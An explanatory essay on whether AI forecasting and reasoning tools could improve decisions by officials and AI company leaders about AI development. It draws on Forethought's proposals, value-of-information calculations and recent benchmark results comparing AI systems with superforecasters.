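# Giving decision-makers better AI reasoning tools: would it change how AI is developed?

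## What is the proposal, and what must be true for it to work?

AI reasoning tools are AI systems that forecast events, analyse situations, check claims or help groups deliberate, while leaving the decision to people. Since about 2024, a small number of researchers and funders have argued that these tools could make the development of AI itself go better. The people who steer AI include senior officials and politicians with power over AI policy, and the leaders of frontier AI companies, which build the most capable systems. Proponents think these people are likely to make serious mistakes, because the technology moves quickly and few of them can see where it is heading. They argue that decision-makers would make fewer mistakes if they had better forecasts and analysis.

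Suppose a minister has a week to decide whether companies must pass an outside test before they release a new kind of AI model. The minister types the question into a forecasting tool, which turns it into questions with checkable answers. The tool estimates that the chance of a cyberattack within a year that uses the model and costs more than $1 billion is 8% without the test and 3% with it. It also lists the evidence behind each number and shows how accurate its past estimates on similar questions were. The head of a company could ask a similar question before releasing a model or pausing work on the next one. The hope is that either of them would make a better decision with the tool than after reading a briefing note and taking a few phone calls.

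### Where the idea comes from

An early version of the proposal appeared in August 2024 in *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?*, published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. Forethought uses "epistemics" to mean how people come to know things. The author, Lukas Finnveden, argued that most of the risk of AI systems seizing control from humans comes from "unforced errors", because hardly any powerful person wants that outcome but many underestimate how likely it is. He wrote that his estimate of its probability would fall by more than half if people were going to hold well-calibrated beliefs about the danger. The estimate is one person's judgement, and it assumes that leaders who see the danger accurately would also be willing and able to act on it.

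Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt turned the idea into a programme of work in Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (March 2025). The paper identifies three groups of AI applications that could lower existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. Epistemic applications, such as forecasting and fact-checking, help people see problems coming. A second group helps rivals negotiate and verify agreements. The third targets particular dangers directly, for example by automating research into AI safety or screening for new pathogens.

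The proposal's central argument is that a modest speed-up could put a protective AI ability ahead of the dangerous one it is meant to counter, because a few months can separate one level of ability from the next when AI is improving fast. Companies will eventually build most applications that people will pay for, so nobody should expect to bring one forward by decades. But markets take time and leave gaps. Extra money and labour might advance an obviously profitable application by only a few weeks, and a neglected one by many months or even years. If a dangerous capability will arrive in month 20, and a tool good enough to warn ministers about it in month 23, a four-month speed-up would deliver the tool in month 19, in time to warn them, but it would achieve nothing against that danger if the tool were due in month 30.

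Forethought lists several ways to gain those months. Developers can build training datasets that do not yet exist, such as records of identified mistakes in decision-making. They can build scaffolding, the software that surrounds a model and organises its work on a task. They can persuade whoever controls large amounts of computing power to use some of it for these applications. Or they can work on obstacles that have little to do with AI, such as a clumsy interface or a customer's worries about privacy. One attraction is that a team can start on its own, whereas slowing down a dangerous technology usually requires many parties to agree.

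Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt concluded that "perhaps around 30%" of people working on existential risk should already be focusing on this, and that the right share could later exceed half. They offered no calculation for the figure. 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers, draws heavily on their paper in its profile *Using AI to enhance societal decision making*, but is more cautious. It recommends that perhaps a few hundred more people join, chosen for good judgement and a taste for starting things, because the field is immature and some of the work could do harm.

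The most obvious objection is that the market will build these tools anyway. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt (2025), in *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security*, accept much of this objection. Commercial investment may dwarf a charitable project, and new AI systems may make its methods obsolete before it delivers anything. They think the effort can still be worthwhile if the gain comes at a crucial moment, or if it compounds by drawing in further work. 80,000 Hours adds that financial traders will pay for price forecasts, but there is much less commercial pressure to predict other things, and the minister's question is probably one of those.

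Another worry is that better forecasting tools might hasten dangerous AI, since a system that predicts well may also plan well. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt treat any such effect as a downside to weigh case by case. They expect it to be very small for applications at the edge of the field, such as negotiation tools. Forecasting is a harder case, and 80,000 Hours says it might strengthen AI planning.

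### The vocabulary of forecasting

A probability forecast says how likely an event is, such as a 70% chance that parliament passes a certain law by December. A single forecast is hard to judge, because 70% may have been reasonable even if the law fails. A record of many forecasts can show whether a forecaster is well calibrated, meaning that events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. But calibration alone doesn't make forecasts useful. In a place where it rains on three days in ten, someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every morning is calibrated but doesn't help anyone tell which days are more likely to be rainy.

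The Brier score rewards forecasters who are well calibrated and willing to commit to probabilities far from 50%. It is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower is better. The 70% forecast scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the law passes and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it fails. Forecasters average the score over many questions. Anyone who answers 50% to everything gets 0.25.

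Two common ways to combine many people's estimates are prediction markets and prediction polls. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. If a contract that pays $1 if the law passes sells for 62 cents, the price implies a chance of about 62%. A trader who thinks the chance is 80% has a reason to buy, which pushes the price up. In a prediction poll, people state their probabilities directly and a formula combines them. If five analysts answer 50%, 60%, 60%, 70% and 80%, the simple average is 64%, though the formula may give more weight to those with better records. A superforecaster is a person whose forecasts have repeatedly been among the most accurate in scored tournaments, such as someone who finishes in the top few per cent of thousands of entrants two years in a row.

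A conditional forecast estimates what will happen if someone makes a given choice. The minister's 8% without a test and 3% with one are two conditional forecasts. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals*, a call from a large philanthropic funder for work on AI forecasting and reasoning, explains that forecasts should be relevant as well as accurate, because most people would not know what to do differently after learning that a candidate's chances had risen from 45% to 60%. Conditional forecasts are more useful, but they are also harder to check. Once the minister imposes the test, nobody will learn what would have happened without it, so only the 3% forecast can be scored.

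### What the tools would look like

Forethought followed its argument with a set of designs in February 2026. The most relevant are in *Design sketches* (2026), which covers tools for "strategic awareness", meaning a grounded view of one's situation and options.

The simplest proposed tool is a forecasting service as easy to use as a search engine. A user asks something vague, such as how good British AI will be in two years. The tool proposes several measurable versions of the question, finds comparable past cases, searches for current information and produces a probability for each version. It then explains how those versions might differ from what the user meant. Forecasting suits this approach because questions eventually resolve, so developers can score a system and train it on the results. Forethought acknowledges that past cases help least with some of the most important questions.

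Another design automates scenario planning, the practice of working through several possible futures before choosing a course. The user describes a situation and a proposed action. The tool identifies the main actors and simulates their decisions, while a separate "game-master" system judges the consequences. After hundreds of runs, it reports the common outcomes and the points where small changes made a large difference. These results are much harder to check than forecasts, since nobody can grade a scenario about 2030 until then. A bias in the game-master would also affect every run.

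The last tool in the set would automate open-source intelligence (OSINT), the analysis of publicly available information. A user who reads that a rival company has postponed a product could click on the claim and see several possible explanations, with the evidence for each. But the best evidence is often private, and firms that expect this kind of scrutiny may choose more carefully what they reveal. Forethought's *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026), an overview of the series, describes a related tool that, like an executive assistant, would prepare a briefing with the relevant facts for each decision a person faces.

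A reader with experience of scenario planning raised a good objection in the comments on Forethought's *AI tools for strategic awareness*, a short version of the designs. Much of the benefit, the reader wrote, comes from getting the relevant people in a room to think about the future. Officials who receive four finished options from a computer may lose the skill of imagining others, and may feel less tied to the consequences. If that is right, a tool could produce better scenarios than a workshop and still leave officials less prepared.

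Funders have put some money into the idea. The Future of Life Foundation, a non-profit that helps start new organisations, ran a *Fellowship on AI for Human Reasoning* in the San Francisco Bay Area from 14 July to 3 October 2025. It offered stipends of $25,000 to $50,000 to people who would build prototypes, and warned in its announcement that leaders "may be disoriented, misunderstand the situation, or fail to coordinate". Someone involved in the programme later commented on Forethought's newsletter that several of the projects were continuing, some with the foundation's support, and that further fellowships were uncertain. Coefficient Giving planned grants of about $8 million to $10 million in its call for proposals. On 25 February 2026 it announced that it was winding down its Forecasting Fund and expected to support fewer of the proposals than planned.

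The supporters are a small, connected group, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it might seem. The Future of Life Foundation supported Cotton-Barratt's work, 80,000 Hours took much of its profile from the Forethought paper, and Finnveden contributed substantially to Coefficient Giving's call.

### Five links in a chain

A theory of change is an explicit account of how an activity is supposed to produce the result its backers want. The theory of change for AI reasoning tools has five steps.

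1. The tool is accurate, and it answers a question that matters to the decision.
2. It reaches the decision-maker, in time and in a usable form.
3. The decision-maker believes it.
4. It changes the decision.
5. The changed decision changes how AI develops.

Forethought's designs mostly concern whether the tools are accurate, whether they reach decision-makers and whether they are believed. Forethought observes that a tool can be good for an organisation and still go unused, because someone inside has to stake their reputation on adopting it. Coefficient Giving notes that a record of accuracy often fails to convince decision-makers unless it comes with an explanation. In a later article, *AI for AI for Epistemics*, Forethought expects that AI will make these tools increasingly easy to build, and that the hard part will become getting people to trust the right ones. Too much trust is also dangerous,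 because a mediocre tool that wins it early could be difficult to dislodge.

The last two links get much less attention in this literature. A forecast that confirms what a minister already meant to do does not change the decision. Even if the minister does change course, companies may release the same model from another country, or a rival government may carry on as before.

A chain like this can be unlikely to succeed even when each step is likely to. The chances below are invented for illustration. Each one assumes that all the earlier steps have succeeded, so they can be multiplied to get the chance that the whole chain succeeds.

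| Step | Chance of this step | Chance that all steps so far succeed |
|---|---|---|
| The tool is accurate and relevant | 80% | 80% |
| It reaches the decision-maker | 70% | 56% |
| The decision-maker believes it | 70% | 39% |
| It changes the decision | 60% | 24% |
| The changed decision changes how AI develops | 60% | 14% |

Each step is more likely than not to succeed, but the whole chain has only about a 14% chance. A perfect tool would raise the first figure to 100% but the total only to 18%. If competition between companies overwhelms what any one government does, the final step might have a 5% chance instead of 60%. The total would then be 1.2%, and a perfect tool would raise it to 1.5%. The value of a better tool therefore depends heavily on steps that its builders do not control.

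A small chance of success can still justify the cost. Suppose a programme costs $10 million, about what Coefficient Giving planned to spend, and success would prevent $1 billion of harm. The expected benefit is $141 million if the chance of success is 14%, and about $12 million, just above the cost, if it is 1.2%. People who think an AI catastrophe could kill most of humanity would put the harm vastly higher than $1 billion, which is why they find even the lower chance attractive.

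The same tool can also serve many decisions. If each decision had an independent 14% chance of success, five would give a 53% chance of at least one success. Real decisions are not independent, because a minister who distrusts the tool in March will probably distrust it in June. The true figure would therefore lie between 14% and 53%.

These sums include only the good outcomes. If the tools also had a 10% chance of causing equally large harm, perhaps by helping one faction outmanoeuvre everyone else, the expected benefit would fall from $141 million to $41 million in the first case and would be negative at the poorer odds. Forethought calls its tools "double-edged swords" and guesses that they would do more good than harm, especially if many people have access to them, but describes this as a judgement call worth revisiting.

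## When is a better forecast worth anything to the person deciding?

A forecast can be accurate but useless to the person who receives it. In *What is a good forecast?*, Murphy (1993) distinguished the quality of weather forecasts, or how well they match what happens, from their value, or how much people benefit from using them to make decisions. The Brier score measures quality and doesn't account for who reads the forecast or what they could do about it. Palmer and Richardson (2014), in *Decisions, decisions…!*, quote Murphy's statement that "forecasts possess no intrinsic value"; they gain value only by influencing what someone does.

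Decision theorists measure this benefit with the value of information. It is the expected payoff when a person chooses after seeing a signal, minus the expected payoff when the same person chooses without it. A signal is anything the person might learn, such as a forecast or a test result. An expected payoff is the average of the possible payoffs, weighted by their probabilities. In symbols:

Value of information = Σₛ P(s) × maxₐ E[U(a) | s] − maxₐ E[U(a)]

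Here s is a signal, a is an action and U(a) is the payoff from that action. The left-hand term is the average expected payoff from taking the best action after each possible signal, weighted by the chance of that signal. The right-hand term is the expected payoff of the best action without any signal. If the same action is best after every possible signal, the two terms are equal and the information is worth nothing.

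### A worked example

Suppose the head of an AI company must choose between releasing a model now and delaying it six months to fix its weaknesses. Releasing now earns $100 million more than delaying, but it carries a 10% chance that criminals would use the model to cause serious harm, which would cost the company $500 million in damages and lost customers. Assume that a delay would remove this danger. Compared with delaying, releasing now gains $100 million if no harm follows and loses $400 million if it does.

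The break-even probability is the chance of harm at which both choices are equally good. It equals the cost of delay divided by the loss that delay would prevent, or 100/500 = 20%. ECMWF's *Evaluation of ensemble forecasts*, a guide from a European weather centre, gives the same rule to people deciding whether to protect themselves against a storm. At a 10% chance of harm, which is below break-even, the company head should release. The expected payoff from releasing is 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 400 = $50 million.

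Suppose there is now a forecaster with a record of warning before 80% of the releases that would cause serious harm and 10% of those that would not. In 1,000 decisions like this one, 100 releases would cause harm. The forecaster would warn about 80 of them and give false alarms about 90 of the 900 harmless ones. Of its 170 warnings, 80 would be right, so a warning means a 47% chance of harm. It would give the all-clear to the other 830 releases, 20 of which would cause harm, so the chance of harm after an all-clear is 2.4%.

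The head should delay after a warning, because 47% is above 20%, and release after an all-clear. Across the 1,000 decisions, the company would gain $100 million 810 times, lose $400 million 20 times and get nothing 170 times, for an average of $73 million. The forecaster is therefore worth 73 − 50 = $23 million per decision, which is the most the head should pay for it, including the cost of any time spent waiting.

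### How the same forecaster becomes worthless

If serious harm would cost the company only $200 million, the break-even probability rises to 50%. The forecaster is as accurate as before, but the chance of harm is only 47% even after a warning, so the head goes ahead with the release regardless of the forecast. If harm would cost $5 billion, the break-even probability falls to 2%, and the head delays the release even after an all-clear.

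| Loss to the chooser if harm follows | Break-even chance | Choice after an all-clear | Choice after a warning | Value of this forecaster | Value of a perfect forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $80 million | None | Release | Release | $0 | $0 |
| $200 million | 50% | Release | Release | $0 | $10 million |
| $500 million | 20% | Release | Delay | $23 million | $40 million |
| $5 billion | 2% | Delay | Delay | $0 | $90 million |

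Some officials have said they would make the same choice whether the chance was 20% or 40%, which is reasonable for anyone whose break-even point is 50%.

A more accurate tool may not help either. An upgrade might divide the 830 all-clears into 630 with a 0.8% chance of harm and 200 with a 7.5% chance, which would improve the Brier score. But a head whose break-even point is 20% would release in both groups, so the upgrade would be worth nothing to them. To someone with a break-even point of 2%, it would be worth $38 million, because it picks out the releases that are safe enough to allow. The upgrade's value therefore depends on the user's break-even point, which the accuracy figures don't include.

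Sometimes a new option helps the person deciding more than a better forecast does. Suppose the head who would lose $200 million could also release the model only to vetted customers, which would earn $60 million and cost $50 million if harm followed. The head would now choose limited release after a warning and still choose full release after an all-clear, so the forecaster that was worth nothing is now worth about $5 million. But *Making Information More Valuable* (2022) shows that an extra option raises the value of information only if it makes the person's choice more sensitive to what they learn.

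Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, apply the same theory to a company whose AI agent conducts job interviews. They show that a finding has no value if the best repair is the same whatever the finding is, or if the company cannot make repairs. Reviewers scored the agent's interviews roughly every two weeks between March and August 2026, but their findings could improve the live agent only through updates that affected its behaviour, and the company made just three. The findings also went out of date. Zhang and Esposito estimate, imprecisely, that after about five weeks the uncertainty about the agent's reliability was as large as the biggest change they had seen from an update.

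### The company's payoffs and society's

In the table's top row, harm costs the company only $80 million. Suppose the full cost to everyone is $5 billion, and the company bears so little of it because courts can rarely trace an attack to a particular model. The company gains $100 million from a harmless release and still gains $20 million from a harmful one. Release pays better even when harm is certain, so there is no break-even point and a perfect forecast would not change the head's choice.

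For society, an earlier release breaks even at a 2% chance of harm, if the company's $100 million is the whole benefit. (Benefits to users would raise that threshold somewhat.) Since the chance of harm is 10%, a person choosing for everyone would delay. A perfect forecast would let that person release in the nine cases out of ten when it was safe, for an expected gain of $90 million. If the company decides, the same forecast helps nobody, and the release has an expected cost to society of $400 million.

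The figures are invented, but several economic analyses describe the same gap. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that AI companies keep the gains from frontier development but leave the cost of catastrophic risks out of their release decisions. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), companies that face almost no liability for failures spend almost nothing on checking their AI agents. Even a disaster that would ruin the company may not deter it. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models two companies racing to deploy advanced AI, and finds that a catastrophe that would hurt both equally has no effect on when they deploy. A penalty that falls only on the company that deploys an unsafe system does make it wait until the prize is larger.

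Liability can therefore make a forecast useful. If a new law made the company pay $500 million of the $5 billion loss, its break-even point would fall to 20% and it would start to heed warnings. The forecaster would be worth $23 million to the company and $383 million to society, because it would prevent the loss in 8% of cases while causing a delay costing $100 million in 17%. The company would never pay close to $383 million for it, which is a good argument for public or charitable funding. But if the company's own loss were below about $213 million, it would ignore the warnings and the funders would get nothing for their money.

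Real payoffs are much harder to estimate. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026), a model of AI release decisions, assumes outsiders cannot observe the losses from delay and tries a range of values to find where the choice is close. The benefit of delay is uncertain too. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a period of rapid AI progress in which a one-month pause early on reduces total risk, and reduces it more than twice as much if the company moves its research computing into safety work. After about month 16, a pause makes things worse because the AI model already in use is dangerous and little future risk remains for safety research to prevent. A company head may therefore learn more from a forecast of what a delay would achieve than from another estimate of the chance of harm.

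### Why conditional forecasts often help more

The example assumed that delay would remove the danger. Often it would not, and then the head needs two forecasts of harm, one for delaying and one for going ahead. The head should delay if the forecast for going ahead is higher by more than the break-even point.

A forecast of the event alone hides that difference. Suppose a tool gives a 15% chance that criminals will use AI to cause this kind of harm within a year. That figure may be the average of a 30% chance if the company releases the model and zero if it delays, with both choices treated as equally likely. With a break-even point of 20%, the head should then delay. Or the chance may be 15% either way, because criminals could use a rival's model instead. Then delay would prevent nothing and the head should release. The 15% forecast is equally accurate in both cases. *Who Does Withholding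 Delay?* (2026) recommends something close to a separate forecast for each choice when companies decide whether to release model weights, the files that let anyone run a model. A company's release memo would list the groups who might use the model and estimate each one's chance of getting the capability, both if the company restricts the model and if it releases it.

Conditional forecasts also avoid the problem of a forecast changing the outcome in a way that makes it wrong. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) illustrates this with Covid-19. If officials impose social distancing whenever the forecast chance of a surge is above 50%, and distancing always works, then a high forecast prevents the surge and a low one lets it happen, so no single forecast can be right. But a forecaster can correctly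 predict many cases without distancing and few with it, as long as the forecast affects the outcome only through the officials' choice.

Forecasters may also lack an incentive to report honestly. Boeken and colleagues prove that when a forecast influences the decision, ordinary scoring rules, including the Brier score, generally don't make honest reporting the forecaster's best strategy. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) describes a related result for markets that guide decisions, where a fully informed trader with no stake in the outcome can sometimes profit by steering people towards the worse option.

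Researchers have also used conditional forecasts to find questions worth asking. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters, and wrote 75 questions whose answers might change people's views about AI risk. Eight superforecasters then estimated how each answer would change their probability that AI will cause human extinction by 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the study, reports that the new questions resolving in 2030 were on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. The study's measure, which it calls "value of information", is based on changes in belief, so an answer that moved someone from 3% to 6% would count as informative even if that person would do the same thing at either figure.

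### Can free information make a decision worse?

Free information never lowers the expected payoff of a rational person choosing alone, though it may not raise it either. This follows from a theorem by the statistician David Blackwell. His *Comparison of Experiments* (1951) defined one source of information as more informative than another if people could do at least as well with it in every possible decision. The theorem, as stated in *Designing Experiments for External Decision Makers* (Iqbal and Rainforth, 2026), is that this holds exactly when adding noise to the first source can reproduce the second. Adding enough noise to any source leaves no information, so any source is at least as good as none. Philosophers usually credit this special case to I. J. Good's 1967 proof, though *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) identifies a forerunner from 1931.

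The reason is simple. A person who receives a signal can still do whatever they would have done without it, and will do something else only if that looks better. The guarantee covers the average, so a false alarm can still cost the company $100 million on a particular day. It also rests on several assumptions:

- The information costs nothing in money, time or missed opportunities.
- The person has a view of how reliable the source is, updates their beliefs by the rules of probability and picks the action with the highest expected payoff.
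- Receiving the information does not change the outcome or the payoffs.
- The person has exact probabilities. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that the result can fail for someone who will say only that the chance is, for example, between 5% and 30%.
- The person is free to choose again after each signal, and no rival is reacting to what they know.

These assumptions can easily fail in an AI company. If a court would punish a company more severely for ignoring a warning than for never seeking a forecast, its head may prefer not to seek one. Too much trust in a forecast is also a problem. Iqbal and Rainforth show that more informative data can do harm when someone acts on it by a fixed rule. In the example with a $200 million loss, a board that ordered a delay after every warning would reduce the company's expected payoff from $80 million to $79 million, even if the forecaster were free.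 When companies compete, information that helps each one on its own can leave all of them worse off.

AI systems do not reliably weigh information this way either. Tafveez (2026), in *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?*, let four AI models inspect safety evidence before deploying a system. A successful deployment earned 100 points, a failure lost 150 and halting earned nothing. Compared with deploying without inspection, an inspection that always finds a problem that would cause failure is worth 15 points when the chance of a problem is 10%, and 105 points when the chance is 70%. Yet raising the stated chance from 10% to 70% increased GPT-5.5's inspection rate only from 60% to 74%, and no model's rate rose by more than 21 percentage points. Most of the models' explanations still appealed to expected value, so a sensible-sounding explanation is weak evidence that a tool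 has weighed the probabilities properly. Newer models may do better.

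## How good are AI reasoning tools now?

Like the forecaster in the company head's example, AI forecasting systems now have track records. On questions that resolve within a few months, the best systems are about as accurate as superforecasters. There is much less evidence about tools that help people reason, or about forecasts of what ministers and company heads most need to know.

### ForecastBench

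ForecastBench, a project of the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters and the general public. It uses live questions, whose answers nobody knows when the forecasts are due. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), an independent analysis of the scores, describes rounds of 500 questions. Half are dataset questions, which a program writes from regularly updated figures such as share prices. The other half are market questions, which come from prediction markets and other forecasting platforms. One market question was whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record.

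ForecastBench adjusts each Brier score for the difficulty of the questions and converts it to an index:

Index = 100 × (1 − √Brier score)

The best specialised AI systems forecast about as well as the typical superforecaster, according to *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (Harford, 2026). On a scale where a perfect forecaster scores 100 and one who answers 50% to everything scores 50, the AI systems score 68.8 and the superforecaster 68.9. An ordinary person averages 62.8, and language models with no special tuning score just over 61. Even the best forecasters are far from perfect, since someone would score 68.9 by giving a 68.9% chance to each of a list of events that all happened.

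The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* projected that AI would match superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% confidence interval from January 2026 to November 2027. In July 2026, about four months earlier than projected, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The top system, from Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines the forecasts of several models. The evidence of parity is weaker for the systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, which scored behind superforecasters. If they were really as accurate, they would still fall this far behind by chance about 15% of the time.

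The comparison's main weakness is that the human scores are old. Dominus notes that 39 superforecasters made their forecasts on a single day in July 2024, on different questions from those the AI systems now answer. The Forecasting Research Institute adjusts for the different questions with a statistical estimate of difficulty, which it says grows less reliable over time, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. Good Judgment objects in *Not So Fast* that the 2024 forecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their answers, whereas superforecasters normally work in teams, which are more accurate. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the answer, but its objection is fair.

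Another problem is that forecasters can see a recent market price for each market question. Dominus calculates that three-quarters of the entries on the leaderboard scored no better than they would have by submitting that price unchanged. Only Cassi's system and the superforecasters came close to clearly beating the market. The benchmark's own simple models scored 68.1 on market questions with the price and 51.5 without it, barely better than answering 50% every time. Those models could not search for news, so the second score understates what a full system can do without a price. But performance without a price matters to a minister, who can look up market prices for free and will mostly ask questions that no market covers.

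### FutureEval

Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, runs a series of tournaments called FutureEval and collects new human forecasts for each one. In the spring 2026 season, 173 bots, some entered by Metaculus and others admitted by it, answered 297 scored questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Ten "Pro Forecasters", whom Metaculus selects for their excellent records, answered 99 of the same questions. The Pros had three days for each question and could confer, while the bots had 90 minutes and could not see the Pros' answers.

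Metaculus then compared the ten Pros with a team of the ten best bots. It chose those bots by their results on questions the Pros did not answer, so a bot could not join the team through luck on the shared ones. For yes/no questions, the team's forecast is the median of its members' forecasts, and the score is:

Score = 100 × ln(bots' probability for what happened ÷ Pros' probability for what happened)

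A score of zero means a tie, and a negative score means the Pros did better. The last column of the table illustrates each average score with an example.

| Season | Bot team's average score | If the Pros gave 60% to what happened, the bots gave |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | 54% |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | 55% |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | 50% |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | 49% |
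| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 59% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 60% |

In the newest results, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, published 1 December 2026), the remaining gap is far too small to distinguish from luck. The best individual Pros still took the top four places and six of the top ten when Wilson ranked people and bots together, down from nine of the top ten in spring. The bots also vary a lot in quality. A team of all 274 scored −12.1, so a buyer who picked one without checking its record could do much worse than the headline result.

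Both tests therefore support the projection of parity by November 2026, at least for short-term questions, though neither shows AI clearly ahead. Some forecasters have changed their minds as a result. de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, had written a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. By August 2026, AI systems held five of the top ten places in another Metaculus tournament, including first, and de Neufville judged that they were close to human performance. (De Neufville works with Preseen, a company that builds such systems.)

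For a minister with a week to decide, the fall in cost may matter more than a small gain in accuracy. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) estimates that getting a forecast from a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes several weeks. A review by Metaculus found that the 15 best bots in its autumn 2025 tournament spent about $1.40 per question. Metaculus also found that good scaffolding improved forecasts about as much as nine months of progress in the underlying models. Alexander similarly thinks that ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind the specialised systems, so a minister who asks a chatbot will probably get a somewhat worse forecast than the leaderboards imply.

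### Why old questions flatter a model

Developers often test a system on questions that have already resolved, a practice known as backtesting. It gives them hundreds of scores in a day, when a live test would take months. But a system can look better in a backtest than it will be in use:

- The model may have learned the answer in training. Telling it to forget does not work well. Metaculus cites an experiment that found a 52% gap in Brier scores between models that were pretending not to know the outcome and models that really did not know.
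- A search may reveal the answer. An article dated before the event may have been online under the wrong date, or its publisher may have updated it afterwards.
- Developers can adjust the system after seeing the results. In 2024, Phan and colleagues reported that their system had beaten a human crowd on 177 past questions, with a Brier score of 0.093 against 0.095. Before a statistical correction, which they did not apply to the crowd's forecasts, the system had scored 0.100 and lost.
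- A newer model may know more about the period even if it does not know the outcome. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, acknowledges that this could have helped Claude Opus 5 in one of its own backtests, because a model that knows the recent news can search more precisely.

For these reasons, Metaculus rejected the early claims that AI had matched superforecasters. The live results from 2026 are much better evidence, because the systems made those forecasts before anyone knew what would happen.

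### Tools that help people reason

Because people still make the decisions, it also matters whether they think better when they use a tool. Most experiments testing this are from 2024 and used models that are now obsolete.

In the best-known forecasting trial, *AI-Augmented Predictions* (2024), Schoenegger and colleagues asked 991 people to answer six forecasting questions. Some could consult an assistant based on GPT-4 Turbo, while a control group had a weaker model that did not give numerical forecasts. The GPT-4 Turbo assistant improved accuracy by 24% to 28%, according to Metaculus's review.

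The researchers tested two versions of the assistant. They told one to forecast like a superforecaster and the other to be overconfident and ignore base rates (how often similar events happened in the past). Both versions helped, so the trial is good evidence that people forecast better after talking to a stronger model, but weak evidence that careful design of the assistant adds much. The trial also had only six questions, and the results on one were unusual enough to affect the size of the gain.

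Models have since improved so much that it may be more useful to ask whether a person can still improve on the machine's forecast. Good Judgment keeps people involved in all its client work and has not found that language models equal its superforecasters there, though it says the sample is small. de Neufville points out that AI can do in half an hour the research that would take a person a week. One system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic to answer a single question. But AI systems still sometimes misapply the rules of probability or miss connections that other forecasters would make. A person who can spot those errors should help, but overriding good forecasts on a hunch will make them worse.

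As with scenario planning, officials who leave forecasting to a tool may miss the benefits of doing it themselves. Harford cites research by Tetlock, Mellers and Arkes which found that taking part in forecasting tournaments tends to reduce political polarisation, presumably because good forecasting requires an open mind.

AI can also help a group find common ground. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested this in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), using a Google DeepMind system called the Habermas Machine. Each member of a small group wrote an opinion on a political question. The system drafted several group statements, predicted how each member would rank them and chose the one with the broadest predicted support. The members then criticised that statement, and the system revised it.

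More than 5,700 people in Britain took part in the experiments. They preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and their views tended to move closer together. The researchers found similar results in an online citizens' assembly with a representative sample of the British public. A 56% preference is a modest advantage, but the system can serve many groups at once, which human mediators cannot. It is less clear how much the system would help with AI policy. The participants didn't have to answer to an organisation, as officials from rival ministries or companies do, and a statement that everyone in a group likes can still be wrong.

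An AI fact-checker can be accurate without helping its users. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna and colleagues (2024) showed people political news headlines, some with a verdict from ChatGPT. The model correctly identified 90% of the false headlines, but its verdicts did not make people significantly better at telling true headlines from false ones, while fact-checks by humans did. People became less likely to believe true headlines that ChatGPT had wrongly labeled false, and more likely to believe false headlines that it had labeled uncertain. Current models make fewer mistakes, but a mostly accurate tool can still mislead people when it is wrong or uncertain.

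### The questions leaders most need answered

ForecastBench and FutureEval can only score questions that resolve fairly soon. Many of those questions are also nearly settled by the time anyone forecasts them. Dominus found that in about half of ForecastBench's market questions, the market price was within five percentage points of 0% or 100%. A minister writing rules for AI needs to know about rare disasters, distant years and the effects of policies that nobody has tried. Skill on short-term questions is some evidence of skill on these other questions, but researchers do not yet know how quickly accuracy declines as questions become less like those in the tests.

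Good and bad forecasts of rare events are hard to tell apart because their scores are so similar. If the true chance of a disaster is 1%, a tool that forecasts 3% will have a Brier score only 0.0004 worse, on average, than one that forecasts 1%. That is one-fortieth of AI systems' yearly improvement on ForecastBench, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* (2025). Yet for a company head whose break-even chance is 2%, as in the example with a $5 billion loss, the two forecasts lead to opposite decisions. It would take thousands of similar questions to tell reliably which tool was better.

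However good current tools are, they cannot have a track record on five-year forecasts. A forecast about 2031 can't be scored until then, and by that time nobody will be using the tool that made it.

AI systems often consult crowd forecasts, which have weaknesses too. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions and contracts on four platforms. The forecasts generally matched how often events happened, but were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas.

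Conditional forecasts are less well tested than ordinary ones. Alexander reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tried them around November 2025, AI systems did significantly worse on them than on ordinary ones. Experts at the institute expected the gap to close gradually. They thought AI was still behind top superforecasters on conditional questions, and were preparing a benchmark to test this.

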